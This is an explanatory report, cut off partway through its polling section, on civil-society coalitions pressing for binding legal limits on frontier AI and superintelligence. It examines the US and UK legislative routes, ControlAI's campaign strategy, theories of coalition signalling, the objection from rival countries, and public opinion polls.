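# Civil Society Coalitions and the Campaign for Binding Limits on Frontier AI

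## Binding limits on AI and how legislatures adopt them

Since 2023, campaigners in several countries have asked governments to limit by law how powerful artificial intelligence may become. They worry mostly about frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. Many of the campaigners belong to civil society, the organisations outside government and business, such as unions, churches, charities, professional bodies and campaign groups. A coalition is a group of separate organisations or people who publicly coordinate on a shared political demand, and some of the AI campaigns have tried to build coalitions whose members agree on little else. This strategy assumes that lawmakers will accept legal limits once enough voters, and enough kinds of organisation, visibly want them.

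The coalitions want a binding limit, which is a legal rule, backed by penalties, that restricts what AI anyone may develop or deploy. Companies' promises are not binding limits, nor are laws that only require companies to publish information. A legislature can respond to public worry about AI in many ways, several of which do not set a binding limit.

### Frontier AI and superintelligence

*Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a news bulletin from the law firm Pinsent Masons, uses "frontier AI" to mean the very latest models under development, so the systems the term covers keep changing. A legislature that wants a stable rule can instead set a numerical threshold, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, but the threshold also becomes outdated. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,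 a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point out that better algorithms and data keep raising what a model can do with the same computation.

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all domains. The term generally refers to a theoretical AI that would surpass even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Bills define it differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill summary by independent US senator Bernie Sanders and Democratic congressman Greg Casar, sets the bar fairly low. Its definition includes systems that can "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of tasks and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released its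 Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. If Brockman is right, a ban worded this way might cover a product already on sale.

A bill from the British MP Alex Sobel defines the systems it covers by the danger they pose, not by comparison with humans. Pinsent Masons reported that it would cover systems able to seriously damage national security by displacing or subverting the human authorities in charge. The American and British tests can therefore give different results. An AI that outperforms every living mathematician, lawyer and engineer but reliably obeys its operators would meet the American test more easily than the British one. A narrower program that could copy itself between data centres and resist shutdown might meet the British test more easily.

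### From a promise to a prohibition

The weakest kind of rule is a voluntary commitment. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives several examples. Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar pledge in 2023. A company that makes such a pledge decides when its conditions are met and can rewrite it. An act of Congress can also leave compliance voluntary. In September 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act that would have a federal standards body publish guidelines for deploying AI agents. Common Dreams noted that the guidelines are voluntary, so companies could ignore them.

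A disclosure duty is stronger because the law compels companies to disclose. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires companies that supply general-purpose models to publish a summary of the material used to train them, and regulators can fine companies that don't. But a company that discloses everything can still build what it likes, so even a disclosure duty with heavy penalties is not a binding limit in the sense used here.

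An audit duty requires someone outside the company to check its product, but it acts as a limit only if a bad result stops the product from being used. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. It sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish poor results and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

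Requiring approval before deployment keeps a product off the market until an authority allows its release. Since August 2023, China has had a version of this rule, under which companies must pass a security assessment before offering the public generative AI that could sway opinion. The Sanders–Casar bill would also require federal approval, and firms would have to submit plans before development starts. Some proposals would require permission even before training. Scher and colleagues would require it for any model trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and would forbid larger training runs. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24, which is already over their limit.

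A temporary pause stops an activity until some date or event. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to halt the building of new data centres until "legislation is enacted that safeguards the public" from AI's dangers (US Senate, 2026). The pause would last indefinitely unless Congress passed a second law to end it. A pause that ends on an event can therefore be hard to tell from a ban in practice.

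The EU's permanent bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025. They include a ban on some kinds of social scoring, in which an authority or company ranks people by their behaviour and treats them worse for a low score. The superintelligence bills of September 2026 would instead forbid building a system above a certain level of ability or danger, regardless of its intended use. The bills also face the problem of foreign competition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a domestic pause without an international agreement. Both the American and British bills would direct their governments to seek such an agreement.

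Approval requirements, pauses and bans are binding limits when a law imposes them and penalizes violations. A company's self-imposed pause is a voluntary commitment, however long it lasts.

### From an open letter to draft laws

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause quickly, but the laboratories kept training.

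Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed. This was a sign-on statement, a short public text that people or organisations endorse by name. It contained no ask, the campaigners' term for a specific action they request of someone. Because it committed signatories to nothing, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic could both sign it, which probably helps explain why they did.

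Over three and a half years, the demand went from a voluntary six-month pause to a permanent prohibition under criminal law. An October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly backed it. Sobel introduced a ban bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. Sanders and Casar unveiled theirs on 23 September, and it included prison terms of up to 20 years.

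Support in government had not kept pace. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for an agreement like theirs does not yet exist, and campaigners have given their coalitions the job of creating it.

### Where a bill can die in the US Congress

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill with very little effort. The bill then goes to a committee, and most bills get no further. The committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, largely decides which bills receive a hearing and a vote. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to set up federal testing of advanced AI. It went to the Senate's commerce committee that month, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an undated tracking page, records no floor debate on it. The data-centre bill went to the same committee. Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data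 Center Moratorium Act* (2026) listed two actions on it, both from the day Sanders introduced it.

A bill that leaves committee needs floor time, which the majority's leaders control. In the Senate, opponents can also filibuster the bill by keeping debate open until 60 of the 100 senators vote to close it. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so a contested bill normally needs cross-partisan support. This is one reason campaigners value a coalition that includes both conservatives and progressives.

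Senators sometimes try to skip most of these steps by asking for unanimous consent, but the request fails if one senator objects. The Republican John Kennedy made such a request for an AI "kill switch" bill in September 2026, and it failed. The failure shows only that at least one senator opposed passing the bill that way, although The Express Tribune's headline, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), might suggest that a majority voted it down.

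The House and Senate must then pass identical text, and the president can veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, so a strict bill would probably become law only if he changed his mind or a very large majority supported it. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), considered the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass and noted that Congress had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

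Any bill that has not become law lapses when the two-year Congress ends, and its sponsors must then start again. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can sometimes avoid waiting for their own bill to be taken up by attaching its text to one that Congress feels obliged to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation.

### Where a bill can die in the UK Parliament

Britain has fewer barriers, and by far the most important is the need for government support. The government usually has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of its time, so a bill that ministers don't want gets very little time for debate. Bills they do want nearly always pass, because the House of Lords can only delay most bills by about a year and the monarch's assent is a formality.

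Lawmakers who are not ministers propose laws mainly through private member's bills. The Commons sets aside thirteen Fridays a session for these bills, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *What is a Private Members' bill?*, which is too few for most to pass. A lottery at the start of the session gives 20 MPs priority. Other MPs can use the Ten Minute Rule, which the Institute for Government says lets an MP speak for up to ten minutes in favour of introducing a bill and one opponent reply. If the House agrees, the bill has had its first reading. The MP then names a day for the second reading, and the bill waits with the others for debating time.

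At that point the bill may not have been printed. The Hansard Society's *Guide to Private Members' Bills* (2022) notes that an MP who mainly wants publicity is unlikely to print it, though an unprinted bill cannot go past second reading. Parliament's website, in *Private Members' Bill (under the Ten Minute Rule)*, describes such bills as often a chance to voice an opinion "rather than a serious attempt to get a bill passed". Bills low in the queue tend to reach the end of a Friday without debate. The clerk then reads out their titles, and one shout of "Object" is enough to stop each bill. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) records this happening to a bill on lawsuits that silence critics and then to one on ticket sales. The House put each off to another Friday.

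Some bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule do become law. PoliticsHome cites the Sexual Offences Act 1967, which partly decriminalised sex between men in England and Wales. Its sponsor, Leo Abse, introduced it under the rule in 1966, and it passed because the government gave it parliamentary time.

Sobel's bill was introduced the same way, and ministers opposed it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support a ban but had not ruled out narrower measures on national security. A private member's bill may therefore have an effect without passing, by prompting ministers to write their own measures. Campaigners can also try to amend a government bill already in progress. Sobel and the campaign group ControlAI, which drafted the superintelligence bill, proposed amending a cyber security bill to give ministers a last-resort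 power to shut down data centres in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* claims that more than ten MPs from different parties support the proposal. An amendment avoids the need to find parliamentary time for a separate bill, but it still has to get past the government's majority.

### State law and pre-emption

American campaigners can also turn to state legislatures, which may generally make their own rules where Congress has not legislated. Some have done so on AI. State bills must still get through committees, and governors can veto them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a prominent AI safety bill in 2024. But in many states one party controls both chambers and the governorship, and few states give the minority a power like the Senate filibuster. A company that sells nationwide may also find it easier to follow a large state's rule everywhere than to offer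 a separate product in that state.

Federal law can remove state limits on AI through pre-emption, in which a national law or order blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules. Congress can write a national standard as a floor, which leaves states free to go further, or as a ceiling, which does not. A ceiling that required only disclosure could override a state's audit or approval requirement, leaving the country with fewer limits than before the federal law passed. Campaigners who want a federal law therefore have to read its pre-emption clause as closely as its safety rules. A president acting alone has less power to block state laws. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue a state or agencies to withhold money from it, but a court will normally require some basis in the Constitution or an act of Congress before it strikes down a state law.

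### Attention, endorsements, bills and laws

Campaigns announce several kinds of success. One is attention, meaning press coverage, speeches and public discussion of the issue. Another is endorsements from people or organisations that publicly back a demand. A third is the introduction of a bill, which puts a text, or in Britain sometimes only a title, formally before a legislature. A fourth is a law in force, which people must already obey.

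Support for regulation in general is easily confused with support for a particular bill, and an announced bill with an introduced one. Sobel wrote of a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians behind ControlAI's general call for binding regulation. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, counted more than 70 on a letter asking the prime minister to back the bill itself. The gap may partly reflect how long each list was open, but a general call is also easier to sign. Sanders and Casar announced the American bill on 3 September without its full text and unveiled it on 23 September. Roll Call still described it then as "as-yet unnumbered", meaning that Congress had not yet given it the number that an introduced bill carries.

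Many laws take effect months or years after they pass, some depend on a regulator to write the detailed rules, and a court may suspend a law in the meantime. The measures that advance furthest are not necessarily the strictest. A disclosure law in force may well do more good than a ban that exists only as a bill, but it leaves companies free to build the systems that the ban's supporters want to stop.

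## Why broad support might move lawmakers

The campaigners' strategy can work only if broad support changes the behavior of enough lawmakers to pass a law. Churches that sign a statement on superintelligence, and people who tell pollsters they agree with it, have no vote in a legislature.

### The links in the chain

The strategy assumes roughly five steps:

1. People and organisations come to want a limit and say so publicly. They need to have heard of the issue, and to want this limit and not just less AI in general.
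2. Lawmakers notice the support and believe it is real. A lawmaker who suspects that one funder arranged all the letters will discount them.
3. The support gives lawmakers a reason to act. The reason has to outweigh pressure from companies, donors and party leaders.
4. The lawmakers who act include the ones who control the agenda. A hundred backbenchers can't replace a willing minister in Britain, or a willing committee chair in Congress.
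5. The limit survives drafting, enforcement and foreign competition. Opponents who can't defeat a bill may still narrow its definitions until it covers nothing.

If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, the whole chain would have a 17% chance. In practice, the steps don't always happen in order. A lawmaker's speech can generate news coverage that wins more public support, and a serious accident might lead a government to act before any campaign has persuaded it. Still, polls and signature counts mostly measure the first step, so they are weak evidence about the other four.

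### Threat, information and cover

The third step can happen through electoral threat, information or political cover. A campaign may do well at one and badly at the others.

Electoral threat works on lawmakers who expect to lose votes by opposing a limit, whether or not they think the limit is wise. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour), a fundraising essay from ControlAI, argues that polls and public discussion influence governments at least partly by changing what they expect at the next election. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.) The threat is credible only if voters know where their representative stands and have a rival candidate who takes the other side. Sanders seems to have had this in mind when he said that "candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

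Voters also have to care enough about the issue to change their vote. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a district, where 80% favour a limit and 20% oppose it. If 1% of the supporters would change their vote over it, a lawmaker who opposes the limit risks 2,400 votes. If 5% of the opponents would change theirs, perhaps because they work in the industry, a lawmaker who supports the limit risks 3,000. A lawmaker concerned only with votes would side with the 20%. Members of the House of Lords don't face this risk because the public doesn't elect them.

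Information matters to undecided lawmakers, who may not know whether voters want a limit or whether experts think the danger is real. These questions need different evidence. A union's endorsement is decent evidence of what its members will accept, but it provides little evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence. A statement by computer scientists is more useful on control and less useful on public opinion. When a campaign puts both kinds of name on one list, a busy lawmaker may not separate the two kinds of evidence.

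Political cover helps lawmakers who already support binding limits but think it risky to say so. They may fear ridicule or being accused by colleagues of joining the other party's cause. Endorsements from their own side reduce that risk, so a rural conservative probably gets more cover from one evangelical church than from ten trade unions.

Cover can also produce sudden changes, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 with a model of thresholds. In a group of ten lawmakers, one might be willing to speak out alone, another once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to nine. All ten would end up speaking. But if the lawmaker who needed one colleague needed two instead, only the first would speak, although the group's opinions would have hardly changed. A campaign that looks stuck may therefore be one endorsement away from rapid progress, but campaigners will usually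 have no way of knowing this.

### ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, a campaign it has run since March 2025, is one of the more explicit versions of the theory. *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes first designing policies that target superintelligence and the technologies leading to it. The second step is to inform "every relevant person in the democratic process", including lawmakers, civil servants, journalists and civil society, and convince them to take a stance. ControlAI invites any citizen or organisation to carry out the plan independently.

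Besides a ban on deliberately building superintelligence, ControlAI wants to prohibit precursors such as automated AI research, license advanced AI development, and require companies to show, before running a system, that it won't use forbidden capabilities. Individual countries would adopt these rules first and then build pressure for a treaty.

Gabriel Alfour, who originated the plan, divides winning someone over into attention, information, persuasion and action. In *The Spectre Haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) calls persuasion the easiest stage, because people already care about staying alive, and says that ControlAI mostly skips it. In Alfour's experience, most lawmakers have never heard the argument. Alfour thinks many policy organisations have wasted years worrying about seeming respectable when they could have been telling politicians what they believed.

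Miotti and colleagues add that awareness has to spread throughout society, because a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages, and governments will ignore a demand for such a sacrifice if it comes from one small faction. The awareness also has to be of extinction risk specifically. They think a vague dislike of AI leads to half-measures, so they count it as a failure if ControlAI's staff spend time promoting concerns such as job losses or autonomous weapons. This could make it harder for ControlAI to work with unions and other groups whose main concern is one of those harms.

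ControlAI uses all three ways of giving lawmakers a reason to act. Its briefings provide information, its online tools let constituents send messages that imply an electoral threat, and its public list of supporters gives lawmakers political cover. Miotti and colleagues expect the list to grow more easily as it gets longer, because each name makes joining less risky for the next lawmaker.

The plan's weakest point is probably the step from signing a statement to voting for a law. A commenter on Alfour's essay argued that attention and information might be enough to get someone to sign a vague statement, but that a law preventing companies from making a lot of money requires real persuasion. Alfour replied that ControlAI aims for a series of public actions of increasing difficulty. That is a sensible way to build a campaign, but success with the easy actions is fairly weak evidence that the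 hard ones will succeed.

Miotti and colleagues estimate that ControlAI would have about a 10% chance of securing an international ban with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. They list six barriers, such as making the issue one of the ten most salient in the United States and two or three other major countries. If ControlAI had a 68% chance of clearing each barrier, its overall chance would be 10%. But the authors say their figures come mostly from gut feeling. The essay first appeared on the forum LessWrong as *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*. One commenter there objected that nothing in it explained why the higher figure should be 30% and not 3% or 0.3%. An author answered that such formal estimates tend to shrink arbitrarily as people think of more barriers. This is a fair reason to distrust a formal estimate, but it doesn't make the gut feeling more accurate.

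### An illustration of signalling

How much a lawmaker can learn from a coalition depends on who is in it. In a hypothetical example, a lawmaker thinks there is a 30% chance that a limit on frontier AI has broad support.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on a lawmaker's belief that support is broad. If the lawmaker starts with a 30% chance, the odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The lawmaker gets the new odds by multiplying this number by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if support were broad than if it were narrow.

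If three like-minded campaign groups endorse the limit but two simply copy the third, the lawmaker has really seen only one decision. These groups like regulation, so there is an 80% chance that they would endorse the limit if support were broad and a 60% chance even if it were narrow. The ratio is 80/60, or 1.33, which raises the odds that support is broad to 0.57, a probability of about 36%.

Suppose a union, an evangelical church and a business association each decide independently whether to endorse the limit. Each has a 60% chance of endorsing it if support is broad and a 30% chance if support is narrow, so each endorsement doubles the odds that support is broad. If all three endorse it, the odds rise eightfold to 3.4, or a probability of about 77%.

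| What the lawmaker knows | Combined ratio | Belief in broad support |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1 | 30% |
| Three like-minded groups endorsed, two by copying | 1.33 | 36% |
| The same groups, if the lawmaker misses the copying | 2.37 | 50% |
| Three independent groups from different camps endorsed | 8 | 77% |
| At least three of twenty such groups endorsed | 1.04 | 31% |

The last row matters because campaigns rarely disclose which groups turned them down. If organisers approached twenty independent groups, each with the same chances of endorsing as the union, they would almost certainly get at least three endorsements even if support were narrow. A lawmaker would learn almost nothing from hearing that at least three had agreed, so a sensible one would also ask which groups had declined.

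Real groups are also less independent than the ones in the example. A union and a church may have read the same article or heard the same campaigner. And a lawmaker who believes that support is broad can't conclude from this that voters care much about the issue or that the limit would work.

### When a coalition holds back evidence

Some political scientists think diverse coalitions are persuasive because they are hard to form. Groups that usually disagree have to give something up to work together, so their cooperation suggests that the policy is good. Dodyk (2024), in *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions*, suggests that coalitions may sometimes succeed instead because they let their members show a policymaker less evidence.

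In Dodyk's model, two groups are on the same side of a debate but want somewhat different policies. Each policy is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. A group can pay to research its proposal. It can then show the policymaker the result or hide it, but can't fake it. The policymaker cares only about quality, and adopts a proposal only if it looks at least as good as the alternative, which may be the status quo. The groups care only about how close the adopted policy is to the one they want. If they form a coalition, they must back a single proposal, and they share their research before deciding what to show.

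In Dodyk's numerical illustration of the model, an unresearched proposal has a 25% chance of being good. One favourable result raises this to 60%, and two raise it to 87%. If the policymaker knows only that at least one of two results was favourable, the chance is 51%, because the coalition may be hiding an unfavourable one.

The groups' strategy depends on how good the alternative is. Suppose it is good enough that the policymaker will accept only a proposal with more than a 60% chance of being good. One favourable result is not enough to meet that threshold, so the groups combine their research and need two favourable results to succeed. Dodyk calls this pooling resources. It can give the policymaker more information than separate lobbying, but groups do it only if their aims are fairly close.

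Suppose the alternative is poor, and the policymaker will accept a proposal with a 51% chance of being good. One group researches the joint proposal, and if the result is bad, the other group tries again. If either result is favourable, they show it to the policymaker. The coalition succeeds 45% of the time, compared with 30% for a proposal that depends on a single piece of research. But only 51% of its adopted policies are good, compared with 60%. Dodyk calls this a persuasive coalition. It forms when the groups are moderately far apart. Groups that nearly agree would rather lobby separately, because neither minds much if the other's version wins.

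If the policymaker's requirement lies between 51% and 60%, the groups may form what Dodyk calls a moderating coalition. Only one of them does any research, and they cooperate mainly to avoid competing.

In Dodyk's model, both groups in a persuasive coalition must be willing to pay for research, so their joint proposal has to suit both fairly well. A moderating coalition needs only one group willing to do so and can settle on a more lopsided policy. A policymaker who sees a very even compromise might therefore suspect a persuasive coalition and a lower-quality policy. In a later set of slides, *An Informational Theory of Lobbying Coalitions*, Dodyk also considers groups with different expertise. Their coalition covers more aspects of a policy, but the policymaker doesn't necessarily end up better informed than if the groups had competed.

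One of Dodyk's examples is the US Climate Action Partnership, in which companies such as BP and environmental groups agreed on a plan for trading carbon permits. The plan, which had weak emissions targets, became the model for a bill that passed the House in 2009 but failed in the Senate. The case shows that a broad coalition can weaken a policy, though it isn't evidence that the members hid anything.

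In Dodyk's model, a policymaker does better without a coalition when the status quo is bad. This is awkward for AI campaigners, who argue that the status quo is very bad. A lawmaker who shares their fears might do better to meet the union, the church and the scientists separately and ask each what is wrong with the bill.

But the model leaves out much of what the campaigners are counting on. Dodyk's policymaker doesn't fear voters or need political cover. Churches don't usually commission research on licensing schemes, and most of them presumably care whether a policy works. Dodyk also assumes that evidence about one policy reveals nothing about a similar one, and acknowledges that relaxing this assumption changes the analysis, although the main message broadly survives. The warning applies best to coalitions that present technical evidence jointly. Studies of real lobbying can't easily show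 which theory is right by counting wins, because diverse coalitions should often do well under both Dodyk's theory and the more flattering one.

### Concentrated and diffuse interests

Even if lawmakers read the signals correctly, supporters of a limit may lose because they are badly organised. The economist Mancur Olson made the classic argument for this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a law would cost five companies $2 billion each and bring 100 million people a benefit worth $200 each. The public would gain $20 billion, twice what the companies would lose. But each company has enough at stake to hire lobbyists even if the other four do nothing. If the law passes, each member of the public gets the $200 whether or not they helped to pass it, and one person's donation won't change the outcome, so most people leave the work to others.

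British records fit this pattern. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that companies and others favourable to AI had at least 530 documented meetings with ministers about AI in the fifteen months to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. The comparison comes from members of a group with ties to ControlAI, and ministers may meet companies without doing what they ask. ControlAI had also concentrated on backbenchers. Even allowing for these caveats, a large gap remains.

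Miotti and colleagues reply that extinction is a special case. Almost nobody wants to die, so they expect little of the conflict between interests that makes other campaigns expensive. This doesn't address Olson's objection that people fail to organise even when they all want the same thing, because each can benefit from the others' work. People would benefit from survival whether or not they had campaigned for it. Company executives may also lobby against a limit without wanting anyone to die, because they think the risk is small or that a competitor will build the system anyway.

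Lobbying coalitions offer a better answer to the collective action problem because, as Dodyk notes, they consist of groups that have already solved it. Olson recognised that large groups do organise when membership brings some private benefit, such as help in a dispute with an employer, and that they can then lobby as a sideline. Unions, churches and professional bodies already have members, staff and income, so an AI campaign that recruits them doesn't have to organise millions of people from nothing.

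The problem can recur among the organisations, though. A union can ask a minister for only a limited number of favours, and will probably use them for pay and jobs. Signing a statement about AI takes little effort, and the union may leave the harder lobbying to the other signatories. Companies can form coalitions too. Dodyk's slides describe one set up by biotechnology, grocery and pesticide trade groups to stop US states from requiring labels on genetically modified food. It first backed a bill for voluntary labels, which failed, and then a lax national labelling law, which Congress passed in 2016.

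### The case for working quietly

Some people who share the campaigners' fears would prefer to influence governments in private. An expert can suggest a change to a draft before anyone has taken a public position on it, and a minister can accept the change without appearing to back down. Opponents also have less reason to turn an obscure clause into a partisan fight. Regulators also need workable definitions, thresholds and tests, and a public campaign with a simple message is poorly suited to supplying them.

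ControlAI rejects this approach. Its *Designing the DIP* argues that governments and companies have a limited number of influential posts, so organisations that try to fill them compete with each other, and that secrecy stops other people from joining in. It accuses Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, of trying to place trusted people in power while leaving the public out. It also says that experts who played down extinction risk in public helped keep governments ignorant of it. ControlAI also criticises organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities, because a company can ignore the results and keep building.

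A test has no force unless a rule says what happens after a failure, but public campaigners also use the technical work. A commenter on Alfour's essay noted that Ben Lake, an MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, relied heavily in a speech on experiments by the testing organisation Apollo. The commenter considered it an open question whether demanding a ban achieves more than seeking money for better government testing. Nobody has a fair comparison, partly because successful private lobbying leaves few public traces.

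Quiet lobbying can inform lawmakers, but it doesn't threaten their re-election or give them public support they can cite. It therefore seems better suited to measures that cost companies little than to a limit that would stop them from building their next product.

### The rival-country objection

Broad support at home might also produce a law that does no good. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, who as Speaker of the US House has great influence over which bills reach a vote, said that under a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has urged AI companies to slow down but also thinks the United States can't simply stop while China continues, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). If the Chinese laboratories are about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues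 estimate, they would take the lead during a long American pause, and somebody would still build the dangerous system.

One reply is that the lead may be worthless. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes little difference which country builds it, and each government should want all of them to stop. Miotti and colleagues conclude from this that countries' interests align. The argument works only on governments that already think loss of control is likely. An official who puts the risk at 2% may see a large military advantage and a small danger, and will want to build it first. Much of the disagreement about China is therefore about how dangerous the technology is. Bauschard doubts the value of a lead even if people stay in control. He accepts that democracies need strong AI but says Amodei hasn't shown how a small advantage in models would become military domination, since factories,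 energy and alliances matter too.

Legislators could also make a limit conditional. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) suggests that one company stop training more capable models and resume if its rivals don't follow. A national law could work similarly, and a three-month pause would use up perhaps half of a six-month lead. But a government would find it harder to check what laboratories in another country were doing, and it might have to decide on ambiguous evidence whether to let training resume.

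ControlAI's main answer is that national laws are a step towards a treaty. Miotti and colleagues accept that China might refuse to sign, and that the countries that had agreed to a ban would then need to be powerful enough to deter it. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 to a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", their term for AI in general (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The dialogue was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Agreeing to talk is still a long way from agreeing to a shared limit. Also in September, the state-run Global Times published Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in which Chinese experts called for more coordination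 but also said that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China.

A few critics think the campaign could make the race worse. One commenter on the LessWrong version of ControlAI's essay argued that early warnings about AI had led directly to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that politicians who learn how powerful AI could become will want it for themselves. An author replied that founding companies is what entrepreneurs do, while democratic decisions involve many more people, which should favour caution. Another commenter responded to the point that politics had helped limit nuclear weapons by noting that politics had also created them.

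How much the objection matters depends on where a campaign wins support. Britain has less of a lead to lose than the United States, but a British ban would not affect most frontier laboratories. Another commenter told ControlAI that the effort was "US-led or bust", because American politicians mostly deride European AI law and American voters don't follow it. ControlAI thinks two or three highly motivated middle powers could still start negotiations that the United States later takes over.

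## Public opinion on limiting AI

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast and that they want the government to regulate it. Far fewer count it among the issues they care about most. Both results depend a good deal on how the question is asked. The best-known polls on superintelligence come from organisations that campaign to prohibit it.

### The Future of Life Institute's polls

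The Future of Life Institute (FLI) surveyed 2,000 US adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025 and released the results alongside its October statement on superintelligence. Respondents first read short definitions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is provably safe and controllable. It also reports that 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development, while 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible".

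The 64% combines the 30% who chose "never" and the 34% who chose to wait for confirmation of safety, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (FLI funds Transformer's publisher.) Both answers are compatible with FLI's statement, which would lift the prohibition once scientists and the public were satisfied. Only the 30% clearly support a permanent ban.

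FLI described the 5% as supporters of the status quo, and news outlets such as Fortune (2025) repeated the phrase. But someone content with today's rules might not choose an answer about building superhuman AI as quickly as possible. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes FLI's president, Max Tegmark, making the broader claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone who didn't pick the fastest option as an opponent of the race, including the about 31% of the sample who wanted neither a halt nor maximum speed, or had no opinion.

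FLI publicised a second poll in March 2026, on the principles in a declaration that unions, churches and political groups from left and right had just endorsed. The sample was 1,004 likely voters, whom the pollster reached through web panels on 19 and 20 February. *AI Principles* (2026), the published results, gives the answers to five principles about keeping humans in charge:

| Principle, shortened | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Not sure | Disagree |
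|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans stay in control and choose what to delegate | 67% | 16% | 14% | 4% |
| Humans can understand, limit and override AI | 68% | 17% | 13% | 2% |
| Operators can promptly shut down powerful AI | 69% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| No AI that can copy itself, improve itself unaided, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction | 62% | 14% | 18% | 6% |
| No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | 45% | 24% | 24% | 9% |

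The prohibition on superintelligence was the least popular of the five, although 69% agreed with it. A quarter of respondents weren't sure, which is unsurprising for a technology that doesn't exist yet. FLI's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), led with the 83% who agreed that humanity must remain in control. Hardly anyone disagrees with that, even among people who run AI companies, so the figure is weak evidence of support for a binding limit.

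Asking people whether they agreed with a statement probably also raised the numbers. Survey researchers have long known that some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, particularly on subjects they haven't thought about. The poll also used a better method, asking people to choose between two opposing positions. On one such question, 77% preferred AI under human control with a dependable off-switch, and 11% preferred AI with more independence "because speed and scale matter". But few opponents of a ban would argue their case that way, and none of the six opposing statements mentioned China.

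### Polls by organisations with less at stake

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which have no campaign to promote, run a joint polling centre that draws its samples from a panel NORC recruits at random. The centre interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The 64% matches FLI's figure by coincidence, because a person can think AI is developing too fast without wanting to prohibit anything.

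Other pollsters asked about regulation that autumn, and large majorities favoured it:

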